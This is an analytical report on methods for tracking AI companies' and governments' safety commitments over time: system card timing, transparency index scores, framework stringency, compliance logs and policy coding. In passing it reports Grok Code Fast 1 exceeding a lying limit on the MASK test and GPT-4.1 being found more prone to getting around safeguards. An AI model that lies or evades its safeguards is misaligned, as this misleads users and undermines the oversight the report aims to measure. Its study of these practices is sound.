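| OpenAI | About 25 people left on the Superalignment team (May 2024); team names only (2026) | $7.5 million for outside alignment research (February 2026) | 1–2% of the company's total for the Superalignment team (2023–24, anonymous sources); monitoring adds about 20% to the compute for the work it covers (August 2026) |
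| Anthropic | About 150 product engineers temporarily moved to security, reliability and privacy (spring 2026); team names only (2026) | None found | None found |
| Google DeepMind | None found | None found | None found |
| Meta | Team names only (2026) | None found | None found |
| xAI | None found; did not answer the survey (2026) | None found | None found |

No company in the table has figures from different dates that use the same definition, so none of the five has a comparable series for safety staff, spending or compute. There is also no standard count of their safety papers over the whole period. Comparing OpenAI's 25 researchers in 2024 with a broad count of its safety staff in 2026 would almost certainly show growth, but only because the definition had changed.

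The Future of Life Institute's survey may be the easiest place to start a consistent time series, because the institute publishes its index twice a year and already defines which staff to count. Two rounds of numerical answers from the same company would allow the first like-for-like comparison.

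## Tracking when system cards appear and what they contain

A simple way to measure how promptly a developer publishes a system card is to count the days from first public access to the model until the card comes out. In July 2023, Google and several other companies promised the White House that they would publish a safety report for every major public release more powerful than the best existing models. Nolan and Kahn (2025) report in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that critics accused Google of breaking that promise with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

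### When the clock starts and stops

Public access begins on the first day anyone can use the model by signing up or paying, without the company's individual approval, so previews count. Google called the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental", but 9to5Google reported that it went straight to Gemini Advanced, a paid subscription, and to Google's website for developers. Google publishes technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage, according to *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025).

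The Gemini 2.5 Pro preview opened on 25 March 2025, and Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April, 22 days later. Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* lists 17 June as the release date of the finished version, so the card was 62 days early if measured from that release.

Limited releases need a separate start date. OpenAI's *Changelog*, for example, records that in August 2026 OpenAI offered some models only to "approved defenders" in cybersecurity. An analyst who waits for general access might never assign such a model a start date, even though outsiders are using it.

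It helps to have a written rule for which updates to time as new releases. One option is to include an update if the developer gives the model a new name or version number, or if the model's score on a chosen benchmark rises by more than a set amount.

The delay ends when the first version of the card comes out, but companies often overwrite that date. Google's copy of the Gemini 2.5 Pro card was later marked "updated May 9, 2025", and Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a list of its cards, gives 27 June. Using those dates would turn a delay of 22 days into one of 45 or 94. The original April date survives in a copy on another website, so an analyst should save each card on the day it appears. Later edits belong in a separate log because many are trivial. For example, ConductAtlas' *Document monitoring timeline*, an automated record of changes to web pages, includes a July 2026 edit to OpenAI's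 GPT-5.5 card that only changed the links at the bottom.

If no card has appeared, the entry should be "missing after 60 days", or however many days have passed, because a blank or a zero would hide the problem.

### Release and publication dates from 2023 to 2026

The table includes the best-known late and missing cards, along with releases whose cards came out on time. "None found" means the company does not appear to have explained the delay.

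| Model | First access | Card | Delay in days | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | Same day | 0 | |
| Claude 3 | 4 March 2024 | Same day | 0 | |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 | Promised a card later |
| OpenAI's Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 | None found |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 | Card was "forthcoming" |
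| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None planned | Missing | Not a frontier model |
| o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | Same day | 0 | |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | Same day | 0 | |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 | None found |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Same day | 0 | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Same day | 0 | |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think update | 12 February 2026 | No card of its own | Disputed | Earlier tests applied |
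| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | Same day | 0 | |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | Same day | 0 | |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 (restricted) | By 13 October 2026 | At most 13 | |

Google told Fortune on 2 April 2025 that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and would publish the card. It did not say whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model, although it had given the British institute earlier versions of Gemini.

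OpenAI did not publish a card for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model", the company told TechCrunch (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). The White House promise covered only models beyond the state of the art, so OpenAI may not have broken it. But OpenAI did depart from its usual practice, since it had published safety reports for its earlier fine-tuned models, according to CyberScoop. CyberScoop also reported that SplxAI, a company that tests AI security, found GPT-4.1 three times more likely than its predecessor to get around safeguards and allow misuse. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini with a card two days after GPT-4.1, so it was choosing which models needed one.

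The Deep Think update shows how much the rule for updates matters. Deep Think is a mode in which Gemini reasons for longer. The updated version scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Gallagher asked whether Google had published any. A spokesperson said the existing evaluations applied because the update ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that Google had done further safety tests before launch.

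A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on that newer model. The higher score doesn't settle this, because longer reasoning can raise a score without a new model. If Google is right, the delay was zero. If Gallagher is right and the 3.1 Pro card covers the update, the delay was 7 days. If the update needed its own card, that card was still missing on 5 November 2026, 266 days later. Google's list does have a separate card for the previous generation, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

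The table doesn't show a steady decline. Its longest completed delay dates from 2024, and the late cards cluster in the first eight months of 2025. An industry-wide rate calculated from the table would be unreliable, because well-known failures are more likely to be included than ordinary releases. To calculate one, an analyst would need every release above a chosen level of capability. Companies' release logs are a better starting point than their lists of cards, which leave out models that have no card.

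### Keeping missing cards in the average

An invented developer, Aspen, releases five models. It publishes system cards for three of them on the day of release and for the fourth 21 days after release. The fifth card is still missing after 60 days. The average delay of the four published cards is 21 / 4 = 5.25 days, which makes Aspen look prompt because it excludes the missing card. If Aspen had never published the late card either, its average delay would be zero.

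Survival analysis, a set of methods that medical researchers use to study how long patients live, avoids this mistake. If a patient is still alive when a study ends, the researchers don't know the final survival time, but they know that it is at least as long as the study. In the same way, Aspen's missing card has a delay of more than 60 days. The most common method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, calculates the share of cards still missing after t days:

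S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over every day up to t on which a card appears

n is the number of releases still without a card just before that day's publications, and d is the number of cards published that day. On day 0, three of Aspen's five releases get cards, which leaves 40% without one. On day 21, one of the remaining two gets a card, so the share falls to 40% × 1/2 = 20% and stays there until the data end on day 60. Counting waits only up to day 60, the average is (0 + 0 + 0 + 21 + 60) / 5 = 16.2 days, about three times the misleading figure.

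The method is most useful when some releases are recent. Suppose Aspen released a sixth model 10 days ago and hasn't published its card. Ignoring this model would keep the share of cards missing at day 21 at 20%, while assuming its card will still be missing then would raise the share to 33%. The Kaplan–Meier estimate counts the model only for the 10 days since its release. After day 0, three of the six cards are missing, or 50%. The sixth model drops out of the count after day 10, and one of the other two missing cards then appears by day 21, which halves the estimate to 25%.

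This assumes models that drop out are about as likely to get a card as those that remain. GPT-4.1 is an exception, because OpenAI said it would not publish a card. Such a model should stay in the count as missing for the whole period. To compare years fairly, an analyst can report the share of cards that appear on the first day, within 30 days and within 90 days.

### Checking what the card contains

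A system card published on time can still contain very little, so a company judged only on delay could improve its record by publishing a near-empty card on release day. Meta's safety report for Llama 4 drew criticism for being short and lacking detail. Google's late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro drew similar criticism. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes an AI governance expert who called the card "meager". Google also kept some safety findings for a separate audit, according to Gülen.

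Safety is often the weakest part of these documents. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 model cards and found technical categories in more than 90% of them, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) examined the public documents for 14 image and video generators. Among the generators with cards, only OpenAI's Sora models had sections on child safety and child sexual abuse material. As the paper notes, a company may have safeguards it does not document, so a low score for a card does not prove that protection is weak.

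A content checklist can give each card 0 to 2 points on five items:

| Item | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Risks tested | Names the risks | Gives results for each risk in the company's framework, or says why it ran no test |
| Methods | Names the tests | Gives the model version, tools, number of attempts and conditions |
| Outside testers | Names them | Also gives their access, their time with the model and their findings |
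| Safeguards | Lists them | Also reports how well they worked in tests |
| Reasons for release | States that the risk is acceptable | Explains how the results led to that decision |

Most of these items match what companies promised to report in the 2023 White House commitments: safety evaluations, important limitations, effects on society and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. That list doesn't include the reasons for release, but without them a reader can't tell whether a worrying result affected the decision.

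The checklist includes details because a section can be accurate and still leave out the main point. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) acknowledges that an automated tool for filling in documentation checks whether the content is correct but not whether it is complete. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a more specific form for models that anyone can download. For instance, a developer that used AI feedback in training would report which model gave the feedback and how much of it people checked.

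Suppose Aspen's card from day 0 scores 3 out of 10 and its card from day 21 scores 8. The later card is far more useful, but users went three weeks without it. An analyst should therefore report both scores instead of combining them.

Results that a company publishes outside its system cards should have their own entries. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* describes OpenAI's Safety Evaluations Hub, where the company updates some test results after launch. These updates can make older cards less important, but they don't explain why OpenAI released a model.

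### What the Foundation Model Transparency Index measures

The best-known attempt to score disclosure over time is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities. It gives each company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it makes public about the resources used to build a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. Two researchers score every item separately, and the companies can then respond. In 2025 the two scorers initially agreed 89.4% of the time.

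The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.7 in 2025. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the earlier progress has reversed. But the companies, indicators and way of gathering information all changed between editions.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
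| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |
| Source of information | Researchers' search | Companies' own reports | Reports from 7 companies, researchers' search for 6 |
| Average, all companies | 37 | 58 | 40.7 |
| Average, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | 44.5 | 51.8 | 38.3 |

The mix of companies explains much of the fall. The 2025 edition added four companies, including xAI and Midjourney, which scored 14 each, and dropped five from the year before. For eight companies, Wan and colleagues give enough figures to compare the two years directly. Their average fell from 52.9 to 47.1, about a third of the headline drop. (The paper prints two different 2025 scores for Anthropic and Meta. The calculations here use 46 and 31, which reproduce the published overall average.)

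That smaller fall combines large changes in both directions. IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, from 56 to 72, while Meta fell from 60 to 31. The average for the four frontier developers in the table fell by 13.5 points, so the decline is not just a result of adding companies with low scores.

Lower scores could still be partly a result of harder questions. In earlier editions, a company could earn a point for describing what its model could do as vaguely as "text generation". In the 2025 edition, it had to state which abilities it had specifically trained the model for. A company that disclosed the same information in both years could therefore lose points. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) said that later editions would adjust the indicators as the field developed. These adjustments keep the index relevant but make its scores harder to compare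 across years.

Scores also depend on how the information is gathered. In 2024 companies wrote their own reports and disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, so much of that year's rise came from taking part in the index. In 2025 only seven companies submitted reports, and the other six scored about half as high on average. Anthropic was one of the six, so some of its 5-point fall may reflect the change in method. But companies that submit no report may also be more secretive in general, which would make part of the gap between the two groups a real difference in transparency.

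The strongest evidence that disclosure fell comes from individual items. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, stopped giving the size of its training data. Meta listed the kinds of harmful behaviour it restricted in Llama 2 but published no similar list for Llama 4. In each case the company disclosed less, regardless of how the scoring changed, but Wan and colleagues present these as examples and don't give an average for the nine unchanged indicators.

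Most of the index also has little to do with how well companies protect people from their models. In the item-by-item scores in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, for example, Anthropic earns a point for naming the program that collects its web data and loses one for not naming the sources of its licensed data.

Ten of the 2025 indicators are closer to what a system card should contain. Five cover risks and five cover safeguards built into the model. OpenAI scored only 35 overall, but it met three of the risk indicators and four of the safeguard indicators. Google met one risk indicator and two safeguard indicators, and xAI met none. Only four of the 13 companies tested for risks before release and published the results when they released the model. Rescoring the 2023 and 2024 models on these ten indicators would measure any fall in safety disclosure much better than the overall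 average does.

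## Scoring company safety frameworks from version to version

A safety framework covers all of a company's most capable models until the company rewrites it, while a system card covers only one model. To track a company's stated standards, an analyst can use a written scoring guide to give each version of its framework a stringency score, which measures how much that version demands. The most detailed scores so far come from SaferAI, a French nonprofit that has rated AI companies' risk management since 2024.

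### Keeping every version

The first step is to save every version of every framework. The changelog in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from the last five months of that period. Someone who had saved the policy every January would have only three of the nine.

Minor versions can contain important changes. Anthropic, for example, excluded many insiders from its security standard in version 2.2, on 14 May 2025. A scorer who had only versions 2.0 and 3.0 would date this change to February 2026, nine months late.

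### Writing the scoring guide

SaferAI's guide has 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. On each criterion, a framework scores 0% if it does not mention the subject, 10% if it barely does, 50% if it covers the subject moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% if it could hardly do better. A promise that the company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may".

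One criterion is whether the company states how much risk it will accept for each kind of danger. Meta scored 75% because it describes the outcomes it wants to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase.

The weights determine how much a change in one criterion affects the total. Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025) gives weights for some of the same criteria. Coverage of known risks counts for half of a group that makes up 40% of its area, and the area makes up 25% of the total, so the criterion counts for 5% of the total (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25). If a company's score on this criterion fell from 50% to 25%, its total would fall by only 1.25 points. In-house staff expertise in finding unknown hazards counts for about 1% of the total,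 so a company could delete an excellent commitment to it and lose only about one point.

SaferAI's scores measure how clear and complete a framework is more than how strict it is. SaferAI acknowledges that a company can earn a good score for a clearly defined capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch dangerous models in time. A company could therefore keep the same score after raising a threshold so that only a more dangerous model triggers stronger safeguards. To detect such changes, an analyst should also label each edited clause as stricter, looser, clearer, vaguer or uncertain.

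### Scoring without knowing the date

The coders who score the frameworks may find a decline because they expect one. Someone else should first remove the dates, version numbers, changelogs and model names, and shuffle the versions. Experienced coders may still recognise a famous document. After scoring each pair of versions, coders can guess which is newer. If they are right much more than half the time, they were not really working blind, and the analyst should report that.

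Two coders should score every version separately before they compare results. SaferAI instead had one researcher score three of the areas and another score governance, then had two more review all the scores. Reviewers can catch mistakes, but seeing the first score may influence them. Their review also doesn't show how often two people working alone would agree.

The raw rate of agreement can be misleading when most commitments are missing. Suppose two coders check 100 possible commitments, each marks 80 as absent, and they agree on 80 of the 100. If they had assigned those marks at random, they would still agree about 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

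κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For a scale with several levels, weighted κ treats a disagreement between 0% and 10% as less serious than one between 0% and 75%.

The analyst should publish the quotes and reasons behind each score, so that a company or critic can challenge a score by pointing to a particular clause. SaferAI did this well, publishing more than 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions for its 780 scores, or about 130 words per score. It also disclosed that it had helped write G42's framework, which came third. Coders should not score a framework they helped write.

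### What SaferAI found

SaferAI's 2026 study gives twelve companies total scores ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would reach 54%, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying commitments that others have made.

These low scores show how far the frameworks fall short of an ambitious benchmark, but showing a decline would require comparable earlier scores. Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI Safety Policies* gave Anthropic 82% and Amazon 58% when Anthropic was the only company with a published framework. SaferAI's lower scores for the two companies, 34% and 18%, are not evidence of a decline, because the two scoring guides measure different things.

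The choice of evidence can also change the ranking. SaferAI puts Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, which considers more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Google DeepMind told TIME that SaferAI's 2025 ratings did not account for all its safety work. That is a good reason not to use a framework score to measure overall safety, but the score can still measure written commitments.

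SaferAI also used 65 criteria in July 2025, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), so its 2025 and 2026 scores are easier to compare. Only xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks between the two sets of scores. The table gives the totals and the scores for identifying risks.

| Company | New framework? | Total, 2025 | Total, 2026 | Identifying risks, 2025 | Identifying risks, 2026 |
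|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | 35% | 34% | 28% | 26% |
| OpenAI | No | 33% | 33% | 27% | 32% |
| Meta | No | 22% | 21% | 33% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 20% | 20% | 17% | 22% |
| xAI | Yes | 18% | 16% | 5% | 22% |

Meta's score for identifying risks fell by 10 points even though its framework stayed the same. SaferAI probably marked it differently, since it went back over other companies' scores whenever it rescored a revised framework. Total scores moved by at most one point for the three companies whose frameworks had not changed. xAI's total fell by two points, only slightly more.

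But xAI's total may combine larger changes in opposite directions. Its score for identifying risks rose by 17 points, which alone would add about 4 points to the total. Since the total fell by 2, the other three areas together must have lowered it by about 6. Some of these changes could also come from differences in how the frameworks were marked, so the clauses themselves are better evidence.

The 2026 study does not cover the version of Anthropic's policy that dropped the pause commitment, because that version came out after SaferAI finished its assessment. SaferAI does not appear to have scored any later version either. The Future of Life Institute grades frameworks separately in its July 2026 index, but it uses a different grading guide, so its letter grades cannot extend SaferAI's series.

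### What xAI and Google DeepMind changed

SaferAI compared xAI's February 2025 framework with its August 2025 one, and version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework with version 3.0. The last column of the table uses the labels suggested above. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough.

| Company and subject | Earlier version | Later version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI: outside tests of safeguards | Committed to them | No commitment; "may" show outside testers unredacted publications | Looser |
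| xAI: alerting law enforcement | Would do so "immediately" | "May notify" | Looser |
| Google DeepMind: monitoring after release | Lists what to monitor, including misuse incidents and further test results | Refers only to "post-market monitoring" | Vaguer |
| Google DeepMind: safety cases | "Will be updated" | "May be updated if deemed necessary" | Looser |
| Google DeepMind: weapons threshold | Names specific dangers, such as a self-replicating agent | Refers to "uplift in reference scenarios" | Vaguer |
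| Google DeepMind: cyber threshold | Two thresholds with numbers | One shared definition | Vaguer |
| Google DeepMind: AI research threshold | Progress speeds up substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | Progress speeds up substantially from "historical rates" | Vaguer |
| Google DeepMind: comparison with rivals | No such provision | A small added risk compared with competitors can help justify a release | Looser |
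| Google DeepMind: oversight | Names three councils | "Appropriate governance function" | Vaguer |

The comparison with rivals matters most for the claim of a race to the bottom, because a competitor's weak safeguards can now make it easier for Google DeepMind to justify a release.

The vaguer clauses may or may not allow more risk. "Historical rates" could mean the same as the old wording, but an outsider can no longer tell when a model has reached the threshold. SaferAI notes that neither company explained its changes, so it is hard to tell whether the companies had learned something or just wanted more freedom.

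Some edits are hard to label as weakening or strengthening a framework. xAI's earlier version referred to "qualified" outside testers, and the later one to "vetted and qualified" testers. SaferAI lists this among the changes that lowered xAI's scores, presumably because it gives xAI more room to turn testers away, but another coder could see it as a stricter requirement.

Counting affected criteria instead of edited clauses would exaggerate the size of a revision. For example, xAI lost points on three criteria when it dropped a single commitment, to outside tests of safeguards. An analyst should count each edited clause once and list the affected criteria beside it.

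SaferAI's two lists also contain only changes that lowered a score, while a balanced record would include improvements. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework added harmful manipulation to the risks it covers. Gallagher describes xAI's February document as a draft made up largely of placeholders and the August one as more complete, with a clear limit on how often a model may lie. However, SaferAI found that the August version dropped specific capability thresholds that were in the draft. xAI had released Grok 4 in July, and it exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

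Whether xAI's standard fell also depends on how the analyst treats drafts. If the February draft counts as a version, xAI later loosened some of its commitments. If only final documents count, the August framework is xAI's first and there is nothing to compare it with. It is best to label drafts and report the result both ways.

### Correcting for a change in method

A change in SaferAI's rating method can be mistaken for a fall in standards. *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* (Chow, 2024) reported that Anthropic scored 2.2 out of 5, equivalent to 44%, in SaferAI's earliest ratings, the best of six companies. In July 2025, under a different method, Anthropic scored 35%, which looks like a loss of nine percentage points.

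TIME attributed the lower score partly to the weaker commitment on insiders and partly to a more detailed method. SaferAI also narrowed the evidence it considered, from all of a company's public documents in 2024, including system cards and research papers, to only frameworks in later ratings. Under the old method, it could count work such as the broad search for unknown risks that Anthropic described in a 2022 paper. The new method excludes such work because a paper does not commit the company to continue it.

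Anthropic had also revised its framework three times since the first ratings. It published version 2.0 two weeks after those ratings. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) called this version "more flexible and nuanced" and said it kept the promise of adequate safeguards. The nine points therefore combine the effects of new evidence, new marking and three new versions, and SaferAI's published totals don't show how much each contributed.

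The change in method also makes the size of the improvement uncertain for companies whose scores rose. Meta went from 14% to 22% and xAI from 0% to 18%. Part of xAI's rise is certainly real, since it had published almost nothing about managing risks in 2024 and had a draft framework by 2025.

To separate the effect of changes in a framework from the effect of changes in the scoring guide, an analyst can score the old framework again with the new guide. For example, the old framework of Elm, an invented company, scored 44 under the old guide. Under the new guide, the old framework scores 38 and the new one scores 35.

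| Elm's framework | Old guide | New guide |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 44 | 38 |
| New version | Not scored | 35 |

Of the nine points Elm appears to have lost, six come from changes to the scoring guide (44 − 38) and three from changes to the framework (38 − 35). A chart that joined 44 to 35 would show a fall three times as large as the one caused by the framework.

The analyst can make a further check by filling the empty cell with the new version's score under the old guide. If that score were 42, Elm's standard would have fallen by two points under the old guide and three under the new one. If it were 46, the standard would have risen under the old guide but fallen under the new one, so the analyst could not claim a clear fall and would have to look at which criteria caused the difference.

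### Choosing between two frameworks

Anthropic has had two frameworks since December 2025, when it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy California's SB 53. According to Gallagher, this document is much less detailed than the Responsible Scaling Policy. It sorts risks into tiers but does not tie those tiers to binding safeguards. She concludes that Anthropic's detailed commitments are voluntary and that only its vague ones are legally binding.

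SaferAI scored Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy rather than its compliance framework because the policy was more comprehensive. If the compliance framework would have scored 15%, for example, an analyst who switched to it in 2026 would report that Anthropic's score had fallen from 34% to 15%, even if neither document had changed. An analyst who used only the compliance framework would miss the loss of the pause commitment in February 2026, because that commitment was in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

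The compliance framework also adds legal force to some of Anthropic's commitments, even if they are weaker than its voluntary ones, because California can fine companies up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. An analyst should therefore keep a separate series of scores for each document and mark which commitments are legally enforceable.

### Tracking compliance separately

Scoring only a framework's text gives a company credit for promises it doesn't keep. Combining that score with the company's compliance rate can hide a decline, because the company can raise that rate by deleting promises it breaks. If a company makes 20 promises and keeps 15, its compliance rate is 75%. If it then deletes the five broken promises, the rate rises to 100%, even though the company does no more for safety than before.

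The broadest study of compliance covers the promises companies made to the White House in 2023, which predate most frameworks. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on each, using only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple scored lowest with 13%, or 4 indicators. Companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company could be protecting its weights well and keeping the details secret. The companies had promised to report publicly on only some of these subjects.

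Differences between companies' scores also need careful interpretation. The first seven companies signed in July 2023 and had about 17 months to act before the cut-off, while Apple signed in July 2024 and had only five. The companies also signed different texts. The July 2023 text applied to models more powerful than the best in the industry, but when eight more companies signed that September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best. A new model from a company behind the frontier could therefore be covered by the September text but not by the July one.

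The study covers a single point in time, so it cannot show whether compliance has risen or fallen. Repeating it could give a misleading trend, because Wang and colleagues searched for anything a company had done since the beginning of 2023. A company that paid outsiders to look for flaws in 2023 and then stopped could still earn the point in a later edition with the same start date, so scores would tend to rise as evidence built up. Each new edition should count only evidence from its own year, and the analyst should rescore earlier years in the same way.

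An analyst can log each framework commitment that comes due and whether the company met it. Sometimes the answer depends on what the text means, as in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity. As Gallagher recounts, OpenAI announced in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the safeguards for that rating. On page 29, it acknowledged that those safeguards might not appear to meet the framework's standard for preventing misbehaviour by the model itself.

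OpenAI called the rule's wording ambiguous, but Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that it was clear. OpenAI reads the rule as covering only models that can also work alone over long periods. Even if that reading is right, the company's compliance is hard to verify, because OpenAI said it had no robust way to test for that ability. If OpenAI later rewrites the rule to match its reading, the analyst should record the edit in the series that tracks the text and leave the original compliance entry unchanged.

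xAI's framework set a 50% limit on lying in the MASK test, and its coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not cover that model. Gallagher objects that the danger of losing control is arguably greater when a model can act on its own, as coding models often do. An exemption for coding models would have been reasonable if the framework had stated it in advance. Without a written exemption, the case looks more like a breach than an honest dispute over wording.

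xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score that Gallagher gives as 49%, just below the limit. The log should count this as a commitment met, although a one-point margin is small. If the test had 1,000 questions, chance alone would typically move the result by about 1.6 points.

An analyst can include disputed cases by reporting a range. Suppose 20 of Elm's commitments come due in one year, and public evidence shows that it met 12 and broke 2. Another 2 are in dispute, and nobody outside the company can check the remaining 4. Elm's compliance rate is then between 60% and 90%. If it meets 13 of 20 and breaks 3 the next year, the range is 65% to 85%. The second range lies within the first, so the log would not show whether compliance had improved or worsened.

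## Coding government policy changes into a time series

A government's AI safety standards are spread across many laws, orders and agency rules that start and end on different dates, whereas a company usually keeps its standards in one or two documents. To plot a trend, an analyst has to record each change with a date, a direction and a weight. Governments have made few major changes since 2023, so how the analyst codes one delayed law or voluntary agreement can noticeably change the result.

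### Methods from pandemic and environmental research

The team behind the Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker faced a similar problem as governments closed and reopened schools, shops and borders. *Variation in government responses to COVID-19* (Hale, Anania and colleagues, 2022) describes how more than a hundred students and staff coded these policies for over 180 countries. For each day, they gave most policies a level on a short scale, noted whether the policy covered the whole country or only part of it, and attached a source. The level went back down when a government lifted a rule, so the same scale captured both tightening and loosening.

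The tracker takes half a point off a policy's level if the policy covers only part of the country, then converts the result to a score from 0 to 100. (The paper describes this deduction the other way round, apparently by mistake.) A rule at level 2 of 3 scores 67 if it is national and 50 if it is regional. The index is the simple average of these scores.

The index counts missing information as zero, which Hale and colleagues acknowledge "punishes" countries that publish less. An AI index built this way would make a country look lax just because nobody had translated its rules. It would also leave out how well governments enforce their policies, as the original index does.

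Research on policy dismantling, the removal or weakening of existing policies, adds a second distinction. *Measuring environmental policy change* (Knill, Schulze and Tosun, 2011) separates a policy's density, the number of rules, from its intensity, the strictness and scope of those rules. The two can move in opposite directions, for example if a treaty obliges a government to pass a new pollution law and the government compensates companies by relaxing an old one.

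Knill and colleagues applied this method to clean-air policy in 24 rich countries from 1976 to 2003. They kept a running total, adding each expansion and subtracting each cut. They did not grade the size of each change, because a tax and an emission limit have no common unit. They also expect the number of rules (density) and their strictness (intensity) to rise together in a young field, since the first rule on a subject is stricter than none. The number of AI rules was therefore a better guide to strictness in 2023 than in 2026, when governments had begun to amend and postpone them.

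*Regulation and its metrics* compares this approach with two other ways of measuring regulation and argues against relying on any single one. This is another reason to publish the separate entries along with any total.

### A codebook for government changes

The codebook below combines the two methods. The last column codes SB 53, California's law on large AI developers.

| Field | What to record | SB 53 |
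|---|---|---|
| Unit | One change to one set of duties; split a law that tightens some duties and loosens others | Duties of large developers |
| Jurisdiction | The government that acted, and its level | California (state) |
| Adoption | Date of final approval or signature | 29 September 2025 |
| Effect | Date on which each duty starts | 1 January 2026 |
| Direction | +1 if stricter, −1 if looser, 0 if unchanged or unclear | +1 |
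| Scope | Developers, systems and risks covered | Large developers must disclose safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers |
| Legal force | 1 for a voluntary agreement, 2 for an executive order, 3 for a law or binding regulation | 3 |
| Enforcement | Who enforces the rule, the penalties, and any cases so far | Fines of up to $1 million per violation; cases not checked |
| Confidence | High if two coders agree after reading the official text, medium if they rely on good secondary sources, low if the meaning is disputed | Medium |

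Legal force and enforcement need separate fields because a binding law may have no penalty, or a penalty that nobody has ever imposed. An executive order is also easier to undo than a law, since a new president can revoke it on the first day in office.

As with company frameworks, coders should copy the wording of each duty. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) does this for rules on reporting serious incidents. It quotes the event that triggers a report and the deadline, and enters "Not specified" where the law omits either.

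Exact dates help prevent double counting. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) says that President Trump revoked his predecessor's main AI order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, and issued a new order afterwards. The timeline in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists only the later order, dated 23 January, and describes it as rescinding earlier AI directives. Someone who combined the two sources could record two loosenings where there was mainly one.

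### What existing datasets measure

Several public datasets cover AI policy, but none of those described here tracks how strict the rules are over time. They are more useful for finding events than for measuring a trend.

The simplest measure is a count of laws. Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) is a running total, so it can never fall, and a law that repealed earlier ones would raise it. Counts also don't show whether a law adds to regulation or limits it. In 2025 Montana passed a Right to Compute Act, which protects the lawful use of computing power for AI from undue government restriction. A count of state AI laws would rise by one for this act, just as it would for SB 53.

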